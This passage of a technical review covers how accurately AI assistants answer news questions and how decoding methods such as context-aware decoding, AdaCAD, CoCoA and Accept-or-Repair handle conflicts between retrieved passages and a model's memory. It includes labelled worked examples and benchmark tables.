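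The BBC had run a smaller version of the study in December 2024, which allows a limited comparison over time. The share of answers to BBC questions with significant issues fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). The share with accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Results improved even though the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second.

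### Later tests of news answers

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the international study on a rolling basis, but no second edition seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures. By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

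Newer assistants have done better on factual questions in other studies. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about emerging news every day for two weeks. Average accuracy was 88.1%, or 91.9% without GPT-4o mini, an older model included for reference. Gemini 3 Flash got about 1 in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 1 in 7. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test of the same kind, the best retrieval systems of 2022 answered about 60% correctly.

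Question sets like these can leave out some of the hardest news questions. The rules for writing questions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026) exclude facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims. This makes grading fairer because the correct answer stays the same, but it also excludes questions like the one about the Myanmar earthquake, which caused many problems in the EBU and BBC study. A high score on stable facts therefore doesn't show that an assistant can follow a developing story.

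*NewsBench* (2026) assessed whole answers and rated their accuracy and sources separately. It used 3,135 prompts to test the versions of four assistants available in May 2026, all with web search. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% of its answers passing, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.5's sources scored 74.3 on average, below Gemini's 78.8 and Claude Opus 4.7's 81.5. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants with similar accuracy had differed widely in sourcing. Both results are reasons to report accuracy and sourcing separately.

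Chatbots also still give out-of-date answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current. Others gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. An assistant can make this mistake even when it copies its source accurately, for instance if it finds an English policy page and the user lives in Scotland.

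Assistants did better with deliberate falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so the label "AI search" hides a difference that matters to readers.

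The sources may also be written by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the pages that four assistants cited and estimated what share were AI-generated. For questions about politics, the share was 6.5% for Copilot, 1.8% for Gemini, 1.4% for ChatGPT and 1.1% for Perplexity. For health questions, it was higher for all four, at 7.6% for Copilot and between 2.3% and 3.6% for the others. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, and detectors can mislabel human writing. But if such a page contains a hallucination, an assistant that summarises it faithfully will repeat the error and cite the page as its source.

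## Applying the contrast only where it helps

Context-aware decoding can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the passage is accurate. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Turkey, and the passage names Ankara but mentions Istanbul several times. The model would answer correctly without the passage, which shifts a little probability from Ankara to Istanbul. The probabilities are invented, and the last column counts only the tokens "Ankara" and "Istanbul".

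| Next token | Without passage | With passage | Ratio | Weight at α = 1 | Share at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ankara | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Istanbul | 0.02 | 0.3 | 15 | 4.5 | 92% |

Ordinary decoding picks Ankara. At α = 1 the contrast picks Istanbul, because the subtraction penalises Ankara for being likely without the passage. Any α above about 0.22 gives the same result. A plausibility constraint with β = 0.1 doesn't prevent this, because Istanbul's probability of 0.3 is well above the cut-off of 0.06.

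### How often correct answers break

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured this harm in *AdaCAD*. They asked Llama-3-70B a set of questions without any passage, then edited each passage to state the model's own answer. Passage and memory now agreed, so a decoding method only had to keep the model's answer. Greedy decoding scored 88.2% on these questions and context-aware decoding 64.0%. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the usual answer, context-aware decoding raised the score from greedy decoding's 51.6% to 79.6%.

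The contrast changes the ranking of candidate tokens even when the passage agrees with the model's memory. In theory it should have no effect in that case, because the predictions with and without the passage would be the same, but in practice they differ enough to matter. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the 20 most probable tokens before and after the contrast. The rank correlation was 0.57 when the passage agreed with the model and 0.56 when it didn't, so the contrast reordered the candidates about equally in both cases.

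Some of the broken answers don't address the question. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama-3-70B with context-aware decoding named a police officer who had climbed the stairs in under eight minutes.

Lee and colleagues found the same harm in newer models. On unedited passages, context-aware decoding turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.7% for sampling a second answer. Among correct answers that appeared in the passage, it made 15.1% of those the model could also give from memory wrong, and 11.5% of those it could not. This fits the explanation that the subtraction penalises what the model already knows. But the two rates differ by less than four points, so the contrast must also cause errors in other ways.

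### Adjusting the strength at each token

Wang and colleagues' remedy, AdaCAD, replaces the fixed contrast strength with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions:

α = JSD(p_with, p_without)

The divergence is measured in bits, so it runs from 0 to 1. For long answers, it is given a minimum of 0.3 because it tends to be low in the first few tokens.

If all the remaining probability in the Turkey example belongs to a single third token, the divergence is 0.13. That is below the 0.22 needed to promote Istanbul, so AdaCAD answers Ankara. In the earlier World Cup example, the passage made the correct answer, "three", more likely but left the outdated "two" ahead. The divergence there is only 0.09, and putting "three" first requires a strength of 0.12, so AdaCAD still answers "two". AdaCAD applies a stronger contrast in the Turkey example, where contrast does harm, than in the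 World Cup example, where it would help, because the divergence measures how far the passage moved the prediction and not whether the prediction improved.

The results show a similar limit. Averaged over four models, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by 13.1 points on NQ-Swap but by only 0.2 points across five other question sets. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with a fixed contrast strength tuned separately for each of those five sets. It averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD and 62.9% for greedy decoding.

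COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tries to find the particular tokens on which passage and memory conflict. It starts from the idea that text in line with the model's knowledge should be about as predictable as the model's own text. For each token y it computes

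shift(y) = −log p_with(y) − H_without

where H_without is the entropy of the prediction without the passage. A softmax turns the shifts into a distribution, and the method treats tokens near either extreme of it as conflicting. With g(y) = log p_with(y) − log p_without(y), the score is then

score(y) = log p_with(y) + α × g(y), if y conflicts

score(y) = log p_without(y) + α × g(y), otherwise

At α = 1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the second line reduces to log p_with(y), which is ordinary decoding. The first line is context-aware decoding at full strength.

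The conflict test depends only on the prediction with the passage, because the entropy at any one position is the same for every candidate token and cancels in the softmax. At the published threshold, the method contrasts tokens that have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, provided there are at least two of them. It also contrasts some of the least probable tokens, but this should rarely matter. The test therefore detects uncertainty about the next token, which may or may not come from a conflict. Istanbul has half of Ankara's probability, so both cities get the full contrast and the method chooses Istanbul.

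COIECD still did less harm than plain context-aware decoding. Yuan and colleagues split Natural Questions by whether the passage conflicted with what Llama-2-13B had learned in training. On questions without a conflict, exact matches fell from 73.1% to 67.5% with context-aware decoding but only to 72.4% with COIECD. Both methods improved the score on questions with a conflict, from 38.5% to 40.5% with context-aware decoding and to 39.9% with COIECD.

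CoCoA, from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combines three signals. D is a divergence between the two predictions (the Rényi divergence, chosen to be more sensitive to improbable tokens). ΔH is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it, which is positive when the passage makes the model more certain. The margin m is the gap between the two most probable tokens when the model has the passage. The formulas are

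s = σ(D + γ × ΔH + δ)

λ = σ(z × log m + log((1 − s) / s))

p ∝ p_with^λ × p_without^(1 − λ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, γ = 1, z = 5 and δ is tiny. The score s is meant to measure conflict, and λ is the weight of the passage.

According to the paper's text, λ should approach 1 when the conflict is severe, but the printed formula does the opposite, because log((1 − s) / s) falls as s rises. A second problem is that a λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two predictions, so it can never favour the passage more than ordinary decoding does. Yet Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama-3-70B's NQ-Swap score from 55.7% to 88.3%, so the program behind these results probably uses a different formula. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, a later comparison by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists CoCoA with an extra term that can push the weight above 1.

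The table gives Llama-3-70B's accuracy with each method on Wang and colleagues' two kinds of passage. The CoCoA figures come from Khandelwal and colleagues, who used the same data.

| Decoding | Passage contradicts the usual answer | Passage agrees with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
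| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

By these numbers, CoCoA nearly solves the problem, but Jiang and colleagues got very different results when they tested the same methods. The table shows their exact-match scores averaged over five benchmarks, one of which they created. The last row is a new rule they propose.

| Decoding | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
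| Greedy | 35.4% | 36.6% | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| Context-aware | 13.2% | 16.4% | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| COIECD | 21.9% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| AdaCAD | 32.1% | 34.6% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| CoCoA | 23.5% | 14.9% | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues' rule | 40.6% | 36.7% | 44.7% | 42.3% |

Of the 16 results for the older contrastive methods, only AdaCAD with Llama-2-13B edged past greedy decoding, by 0.1 points.

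Many of the losses come from answers of the wrong length. The contrast also applies to the token that ends an answer, and a small change in that token's score determines whether the model stops. With a strong contrast, Llama-3-8B gave the right country for a question about pyramids and then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. Exact match gives no credit for any of these answers, though a reader would have accepted the first.

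Length may also explain part of the disagreement about CoCoA. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that CoCoA's released code by default blocks the end-of-answer token at first, which can force long continuations. With Ministral-3-8B, allowing the token raised accuracy on one set of questions from 22.2% to 63.2%. CoCoA is hard to rank when a setting unrelated to its main idea can change its score this much.

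Real retrieval is harder still because the passage may not contain the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) adapted the contrast to such passages in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*. They report better results on open-domain questions, mainly because noisy passages distracted the model less. Yuan and colleagues, however, found no improvement over greedy decoding when they gave the model the top search result for questions it couldn't answer from memory. Greedy decoding and COIECD both got 16.8% right, and context-aware decoding got 16.2%.

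### Deciding which source to favour

Jiang and colleagues argue that these methods share a deeper flaw in that they can only push the answer towards the passage. A negative contrast strength pushes the answer away from the passage. At α = −1 the formula gives exactly the prediction without the passage, and values between −1 and 0 mix the predictions with and without it.

Their rule compares the top token's probability with and without the passage. If it is higher with the passage, α equals the divergence, as in AdaCAD. Otherwise α equals minus the divergence, which moves the answer back towards the model's memory. The probability is higher without the passage in both the Turkey and World Cup examples, so α is negative. In the Turkey example α is −0.13, and Ankara's probability rises from 67% to 75%. In the World Cup example the rule raises the probability of the outdated answer from 56% to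 60%.

Adjusting the formula cannot remove this kind of error. The same World Cup probabilities could arise when a current article corrects a model's outdated memory or, as in the earlier example of an article from 2021, when an old article misleads an up-to-date model. A formula that uses only the two predictions gives the same result in both cases.

Confidence is still informative on average. To test this, Jiang and colleagues asked each model about each fact in three wordings, without a passage. They kept the facts the model always got right or always got wrong and paired them with true or altered passages, with 400 examples of each combination. The table gives exact matches for greedy decoding, then for their rule.

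| Model | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5% → 75.0% | 4.5% → 33.3% | 64.8% → 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3% → 88.0% | 5.3% → 22.5% | 82.8% → 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% → 85.8% | 1.0% → 15.8% | 86.0% → 88.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5% → 84.3% | 1.8% → 17.0% | 93.8% → 93.8% |

In the middle column, greedy decoding gave the right answer at most 5.3% of the time when a false passage contradicted a fact the model had learned well. For example, when an altered passage named Lyon as the capital of France, greedy decoding produced "Lyon". Context-aware decoding was designed for the opposite problem, in which models ignore their documents. On short factual questions like these, models seem to follow the document almost every time, so a method that pushes them further towards it has little left to fix.

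The new rule recovers some of the lost answers, but three of the four models did 2 to 4 points worse when the passage was right and memory was wrong. The paper's abstract describes the gain as coming without such a loss. On the four standard question sets combined, the same three models scored about a point below greedy decoding.

### Switching between the two predictions

Tao and Agrawal go further and mostly give up the subtraction. Their method, No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding, chooses among three options for each token:

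1. If the two predictions are similar (a divergence of at most 0.3) and the one without the passage is decisive, use the prediction without the passage. "Decisive" means that its top token leads the next by at least 0.30.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, use the prediction with the passage.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

The first option copies the no-passage prediction exactly. If it applies at every token, greedy decoding gives the same answer as it would without the passage. No method that always adjusts the logits can guarantee this. In the Turkey example, the first option restores Ankara to 90%. But in the World Cup example, the predictions are also similar and the one from memory also strongly favors one answer, so the method returns "two".

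Tao and Agrawal want to prevent what they call "neutral regression", in which a passage that adds nothing useful causes the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. They measured it on 900 examples made from Natural Questions, 300 of each of three kinds. In the first, the model confidently knew the answer and the passage restated it. In the second, the model knew the answer but the passage contained a plausible alternative, such as a nearby year. In the third, the model answered correctly only with the passage.

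One question of the second kind was when the United States normalised relations with China. The models' correct answer was 1 January 1979. The passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978. Ordinary decoding with the passage and all three contrastive methods changed the answer to 1978, while No-Worse decoding kept 1979.

The same harm appeared in GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, which Tao and Agrawal could test only with and without the passage because OpenAI doesn't expose the full predictions. Passages of the second kind made all five models in the study lose some correct answers, so stronger models are affected too. However, some of these "neutral" passages aren't really neutral. One question is about when the Articles of Confederation took effect, which was in March 1781. Its passage falsely states that all the states had ratified them in 1780, which could mislead a model about the answer rather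 than just distract it.

On the 900 examples, adding the first two options to an existing contrastive method raised its accuracy by 7 to 42 points, depending on the method and model. Tao and Agrawal had tuned the thresholds on examples of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B, so the results for that model are somewhat inflated. They kept the same thresholds for the other two models, which makes those gains more convincing.

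A higher divergence threshold better protects what the model already knows, but it also makes the model less able to use information from a document. In a version without the contrastive option, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased accuracy with tempting passages from 87.6% to 94.4% but cut accuracy with helpful passages from 83.3% to 45.5%.

Tao and Agrawal also ran tests on ten full question sets, including NQ-Swap and PopQA, and scored the answers both by exact match and with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives averages over the ten sets, first for ordinary decoding with the passage and then for No-Worse decoding.

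| Model | Exact match | Model judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 59.4% | 73.4% → 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9% → 62.4% | 74.7% → 78.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 45.8% → 56.2% | 75.3% → 76.5% |

Gains of 10 to 14 points in exact match shrink to between 1 and 4 when the judge accepts answers worded differently from the references. Tao and Agrawal's method still comes out best overall, as they stress, but most of the improvement in exact match probably comes from shorter answers that look more like the references. The comparison is imperfect because the judge seems to have graded a larger set of questions for the two smaller models.

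Their ablation is the most interesting result for contrastive decoding as a whole. Across six sets of examples, the contrastive option handled only 1.1% to 2.0% of tokens, but one token can decide an answer, and 5% to 11% of answers used the option at least once. To test how much it mattered, they replaced it with the ordinary prediction made with the passage. On 100 examples from each of four sets, accuracy stayed the same on three and rose from 51% to 52% on NQ-Swap, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing between two ordinary predictions.

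### Checking the answer before changing it

Lee and colleagues' method, Accept-or-Repair, waits until the model has produced a whole answer and then checks whether the passage contains it. It works as follows:

1. The model samples an answer in the ordinary way, with the passage in the prompt.
2. A support test looks for the answer in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. If the exact words are there, the method returns the answer unchanged.
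3. If they are not, the model also answers the question without the passage, which shows what it would say from memory.
4. The model tries a repair with context-aware decoding at α = 1. If the repair fails the support test, the model tries another at α = 2, this time subtracting the predictions it makes when told to ignore the passage.
5. A memory veto rejects any repair that repeats the answer from memory when the passage favours a different one.
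6. If no repair passes, the method returns the first one that the veto allows, or else the original answer.

For multiple-choice questions, an option passes the support test only if its text is in the passage and no other option's text is. For these questions, the veto compares how many of each option's words occur in the passage. If another option has more words in the passage than the one the model chose from memory, the method blocks the remembered option's letter during the repair.

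In one test, the question was how many games in a row the University of Connecticut women's basketball team had won. According to the passage, the team had the two longest winning streaks, the longer of which was 111 games. Qwen3-8B answered "111", but context-aware decoding changed this to "two". Accept-or-Repair found "111" in the passage and kept it.

The main comparison covers the six models that Lee and colleagues used to test contrast strength. The counterfactual score is the average of the NQ-Swap and FaithEval scores, and the ordinary score is the average across three datasets with unedited passages. Figures in brackets are changes from plain sampling.

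| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 (+7.8) | 72.6 (−2.1) |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 (+3.2) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| COIECD | 68.0 (+7.7) | 72.8 (−1.9) |
| No-Worse decoding | 60.6 (+0.3) | 74.8 (+0.1) |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 (+2.2) | 74.6 (0.0) |
| Strict prompt and context-aware decoding | 69.9 (+9.6) | 71.1 (−3.6) |
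| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 (+12.5) | 77.0 (+2.3) |

The strict prompt, which tells the model to use only the passage, gained 2.2 points on counterfactual passages with no loss on ordinary ones, so it is sensible to try first. Adding the contrast to this prompt produced the largest gain on counterfactual passages among the older methods, but also the largest loss on ordinary ones.

COIECD's figures are almost the same as those of context-aware decoding because Lee and colleagues, after trying several settings, chose a strength of 2 for it. Under its formula, that value applies the ordinary contrast at α = 1 even to tokens it treats as free of conflict. At the original strength of 1, its gains were 1.9 points on counterfactual passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones.

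No-Worse decoding had little effect. With Qwen3-8B, it used its contrastive option for at most 0.5% of tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because when a passage contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model scores by following the passage, whereas Tao and Agrawal designed the method to protect correct answers from unhelpful or tempting passages.

The support test alone removes the harm to correct answers. When Lee and colleagues kept every supported answer and used context-aware decoding for the rest, without the veto or a second repair, the ordinary score rose from 72.6 to 76.0. The counterfactual score rose only from 68.1 to 68.3. The full method made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong on ordinary passages. In those four cases, the answer appeared in the passage only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian".

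The contrast itself helped here, unlike in Tao and Agrawal's ablation. Averaged over both kinds of passage, plain sampling scored 67.5 and Accept-or-Repair scored 74.9. Accept-or-Repair scored 71.9 when the repairs were sampled from the strict prompt instead of by contrast, so the checks and stricter prompt account for about 60% of the gain and the contrast for the other 40%. The two findings are compatible because Tao and Agrawal used the contrast when the model was uncertain, while Lee and colleagues used it when the answer was missing from the passage, which is a much better sign of an error.

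Accept-or-Repair also improved scores in other settings. With greedy decoding, it averaged 73.9 across four models, compared with 66.6 for plain greedy decoding and 67.3 for the contrast. On OLMo-2-13B, context-aware decoding lowered the average from 68.6 to 60.1, while Accept-or-Repair raised it to 75.0.

### What word matching misses

The support test works well on NQ-Swap partly because the dataset replaces every mention of the original answer, so an answer from memory usually isn't in the passage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the test caught 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original. Asking the model to check its own answer, using a separate model to judge support, and looking for low-probability answers each caught only 54–55%.

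Real documents about a change usually mention the old state of affairs too. For example, a report that Leo XIV has succeeded Francis contains both names. If an assistant with an outdated memory answers "Francis" when asked who is pope, the answer passes the support test and the method keeps it. Lee and colleagues looked at ordinary questions where the passage also contained a wrong answer that the model gave from memory. These made up 7% to 21% of each set. Accept-or-Repair still scored highest on them, but the passages weren't chosen for describing a change.

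An answer can also appear in the passage and still be wrong. "Two" was in the basketball passage, so the test would have accepted it if the model had said it first. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the answers that passed the test shared too few words with the reference answer to count as correct.

The test fails in the other direction when a correct answer is worded differently from the passage or when the model has to calculate it. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues loosened the rule so that it ignores common words and words from the question, and only requires every other word to appear somewhere in the passage. With this version, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on NQ-Swap and 0.7 on ordinary passages. But the looser rule ignores word order, so it treats "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" as the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that summaries and long answers would need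 a better test.

Scoring by shared words may favour a method that selects answers by matching words, so Lee and colleagues had two other models judge the free-form answers. When Qwen2.5-32B was the judge, Accept-or-Repair improved the scores of ordinary answers by only 0.3 points, while context-aware decoding lowered them by 3.8. Indiscriminate contrast therefore does harm answers, but the gain from Accept-or-Repair on ordinary passages seems to be mostly an effect of wording.

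### Benchmarks that reward false answers

Half of the counterfactual score comes from FaithEval, where each passage supports a false option. One question asks which of four things would most likely form a fossil, and the options include a mineral and a bone. The passage claims that minerals are pivotal to fossilisation. Qwen3-14B chose the bone, both with sampling and with context-aware decoding, and this was scored as wrong. When Accept-or-Repair blocked that option, the model chose the mineral, which was scored as correct.

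One program tested on FaithEval uses no language model and simply picks the option with the most words that also appear in the passage. It scored 61.4%, close to the 63.6% for sampling from the six models. Adding the memory veto to plain sampling raised accuracy to 74.5%, slightly above the 73.7% for context-aware decoding. Removing the veto from Accept-or-Repair lowered its score by 6.4 points on FaithEval and did not change it on the other sets. Without FaithEval, Accept-or-Repair's lead over the best older method shrinks to only 1.6 points.

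A model that repeats the altered passage gets full marks on NQ-Swap but none on Jiang and colleagues' test with false passages, so the same behaviour can raise a method's ranking on one test and lower it on the other.

Either way of scoring can be right, depending on whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. Lee and colleagues prompt the model to answer using the passage, so a false answer taken from the passage follows the instruction. None of these comparisons mixes the two kinds of request, so they don't show whether one setting would work for both.

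## Retrieved documents that disagree with one another

A retrieval system usually supplies several documents, and they can contradict one another on a subject missing from the model's training data. Suppose a user asks how much Lee's Market, a fictional grocer, cut its food waste in the second quarter of 2024. One retrieved document gives the correct figure, 8%, and another gives 3%. Context-aware decoding cannot determine which is correct, because it only compares the model's predictions with all the documents to its predictions without them.

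### Two predictions for any number of documents

Jiang and colleagues show that context-aware decoding and its main variants all compare the same two predictions, one made with the retrieved documents and one made without them. The first prediction comes from a prompt that contains all the documents, so the comparison does not show which document supports which token.

Suppose that with both documents in the prompt, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.4. Without them, it gives each 0.05, because its training data didn't mention the company. At α = 1, the share of probability that goes to "3" rises from 56% to 61%, counting only these two tokens. No positive α can reverse their order, because the formula divides both tokens' scores by the same amount.

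If the model had assigned "3" the higher probability without the documents, at 0.10, contrastive decoding would have selected "8". That would be luck, because the choice would depend on how common the two figures are in general, not on anything in the documents.

### Running the model once per document

The alternative is to run the model separately with each document and then decide how much weight to give each prediction. The original RAG system used retrieval scores as the weights, but these scores are a poor guide to which document has the answer. In *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) mixed one passage that contained the answer with similar passages that didn't. The retriever rated the passage with the answer closer to the question than a distracting one only about 57% of the time.

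Qiu and colleagues use the entropy of each prediction instead, and recalculate the weights at every token:

log p(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ × log pⱼ(y) + constant, where wⱼ ∝ exp(−Hⱼ / τ)

Here pⱼ is the prediction made with document j alone, Hⱼ is its entropy, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the document with the lowest entropy. For three of their four models they set τ to 0.1. At that value, a document whose entropy is lower by 0.5 gets about 150 times the weight, so the method mostly follows whichever document makes the model most certain. Running the model on each document separately also removes the effect of a document's position, which matters because models tend to overlook passages in the middle of a long prompt.

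An optional second step contrasts the combined prediction with one made without documents. The no-document prediction comes from whichever of the later layers has the highest entropy, because the final layer can be overconfident and distort the contrast. The table gives the average percentage-point change in accuracy compared with putting all the documents in one prompt, across four question sets and 5, 10 or 20 documents.

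| Model | Retrieval-score weights | Entropy weights | Entropy weights and contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.56 | +2.50 | +11.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1.33 | +1.70 | +3.18 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.02 | +4.32 | +4.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | −1.63 | +1.00 | +1.17 |

Entropy weights beat retrieval scores by about three points or more with three of the models, and by four with Llama-2-7B. The contrast helped the Llama 2 models but made almost no difference to the other two. The large gain for Llama-2-7B did not depend on separating the documents. With five documents from Natural Questions, the full method scored 37.6%, while applying the same contrast to a single prompt with all the documents scored 41.4%.

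These results show that entropy can help a model ignore irrelevant text, which is easier than choosing between conflicting answers. A document that states a false figure can lower the model's entropy as much as one that states the true figure.

Dynamic contrastive decoding (DVD; Jin and colleagues, 2024) also relies on entropy, which it uses to choose among the predictions for individual documents. It then adds two contrasts, one between documents and one between the documents and the model's memory.

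Another approach gives negative weights to documents with low retrieval scores. In *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a softmax turns the retrieval scores into relative weights, which a second formula rescales to run from −1 to 4 in one of the main set-ups. The top document gets 4, a document with half its relative weight gets 1.5, and any document with less than a fifth of it gets a negative number, so the method subtracts that document's prediction. The method did better than other decoding rules on three sets of questions about images. But two documents that give different figures for the same thing will usually have similar retrieval scores, and the method would then add both predictions.

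### Dual-confidence decoding step by step

Li, Khondaker and colleagues designed dual-confidence contrastive decoding for documents that conflict. Besides measuring how certain each document makes the model, it asks the model whether the document answers the question at all. It works as follows:

1. Before answering, the model reads each document alone and says yes or no to whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The document-level confidence q is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
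2. For each new token, the model makes one prediction with all the documents in the prompt and one with each document alone.
3. The method calculates a token-level confidence c for each single-document prediction. It is meant to be high when the model strongly favours one token.
4. It adds the two numbers to get a score, s = q + c, and picks the documents with the highest and lowest scores.
5. The gap between those two scores becomes the contrast strength, ε.
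6. The final logits are z = z_all + ε × (z_highest − z_lowest).

The token-level confidence uses only the ten highest logits:

c = 1 − (1 / ln 10) × Σ (aᵥ / S) × [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(aᵥ + 1)]

Here aᵥ = ln(1 + exp(zᵥ)) + 1 for each token v, S is the sum of the ten aᵥ values, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The formula uses the logits as evidence about an unknown distribution and estimates that distribution's average entropy.

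This example uses the question about Lee's Market, three documents, and invented values for q and the logits. Document A gives 8%, B gives 3%, and C is irrelevant. In each single-document prediction, the other eight of the ten highest logits are all 10.

| Documents in the prompt | q | c | s | Logit of "8" | Logit of "3" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 20 | 10 |
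| B | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | – | – | – | 18 | 18.5 |

With all three documents in one prompt, ordinary decoding picks "3". The method selects A as the strongest document and C as the weakest, so ε = 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86. A's logit for "8" is 10 higher than C's. Multiplying this difference by ε gives 8.6, which raises the combined logit for "8" from 18 to 26.6. The logit for "3" stays at 18.5, so the answer becomes "8".

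The method subtracts the irrelevant document's prediction, which is probably close to what the model would predict with no document. The false document, B, plays no part in the contrast, so the method's success depends on choosing A over B as the strongest document. If the model had rated B as slightly more sufficient than A, the same subtraction would have strengthened the wrong answer.

The example also shows a weakness in the token-level confidence. With document A, the model gives "8" a probability of 99.96%, and with C it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. Yet the formula gives 0.03 for A and 0.02 for C, because aᵥ grows only in proportion to the logit, while probability grows exponentially. If a model's ten highest logits are usually well above zero, as they are here, the result will depend almost entirely on the answer to the yes-or-no question.

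### A benchmark of invented company facts

To test the method, Li and colleagues built DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented internal facts from companies in retail, healthcare and electric vehicles. The three models tested cannot have learned these facts in training, and all scored 0% without documents. DRQA therefore tests conflicts between documents separately from conflicts between documents and a model's memory.

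Each question comes with emails, chats, reports or slides of four kinds:

| Kind of document | Set of five | Set of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| False | 1 | 2 |
| Outdated | 1 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 2 | 5 |

The false documents contain hints of doubt, such as "last I heard" in a chat or "preliminary findings" in a report. The outdated ones are six months to three years older than the correct document and present their figures as current. A date appears above every document, and Li and colleagues intended models to resolve these conflicts by comparing dates.

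The yes-or-no question cannot reveal whether a newer document exists, because the model is given only one document when it answers. The model may still reject many outdated documents because they cover the wrong period. The instructions for writing them required a different time period from the one in the correct answer, and a figure for early 2023, for example, doesn't answer a question about the second quarter of 2024.

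### What the comparison found

The table gives accuracy on DRQA, first with five documents and then with ten. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

| Decoding | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-3-medium (14B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 11.4% / 7.4% | 17.8% / 10.6% | 15.0% / 10.9% |
| Context-aware | 10.9% / 7.4% | 17.8% / 10.2% | 15.5% / 10.6% |
| AdaCAD | 10.9% / 7.9% | 16.7% / 10.7% | 14.6% / 10.7% |
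| Dynamic contrastive | 12.7% / 6.9% | 16.9% / 10.9% | 12.9% / 7.7% |
| CoCoA | 7.7% / 4.8% | 14.6% / 10.7% | 12.9% / 10.6% |
| Dual-confidence | 16.7% / 12.1% | 21.5% / 13.0% | 20.2% / 12.3% |

Dual-confidence decoding did best in all six comparisons. For Qwen3.5-9B with five documents, it gained 3.7 points over ordinary decoding, or 21 more correct answers out of 568. For Phi-3-medium with ten documents, it gained only eight correct answers, which could be chance, but the gains in all six comparisons make a real effect likely. Dynamic contrastive decoding, which also runs the model on each document separately, did worse than ordinary decoding in four of the six.

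Every method lost accuracy when the number of documents rose from five to ten. Of the five added documents, one was false, one was outdated and three were irrelevant, so none repeated the correct answer.

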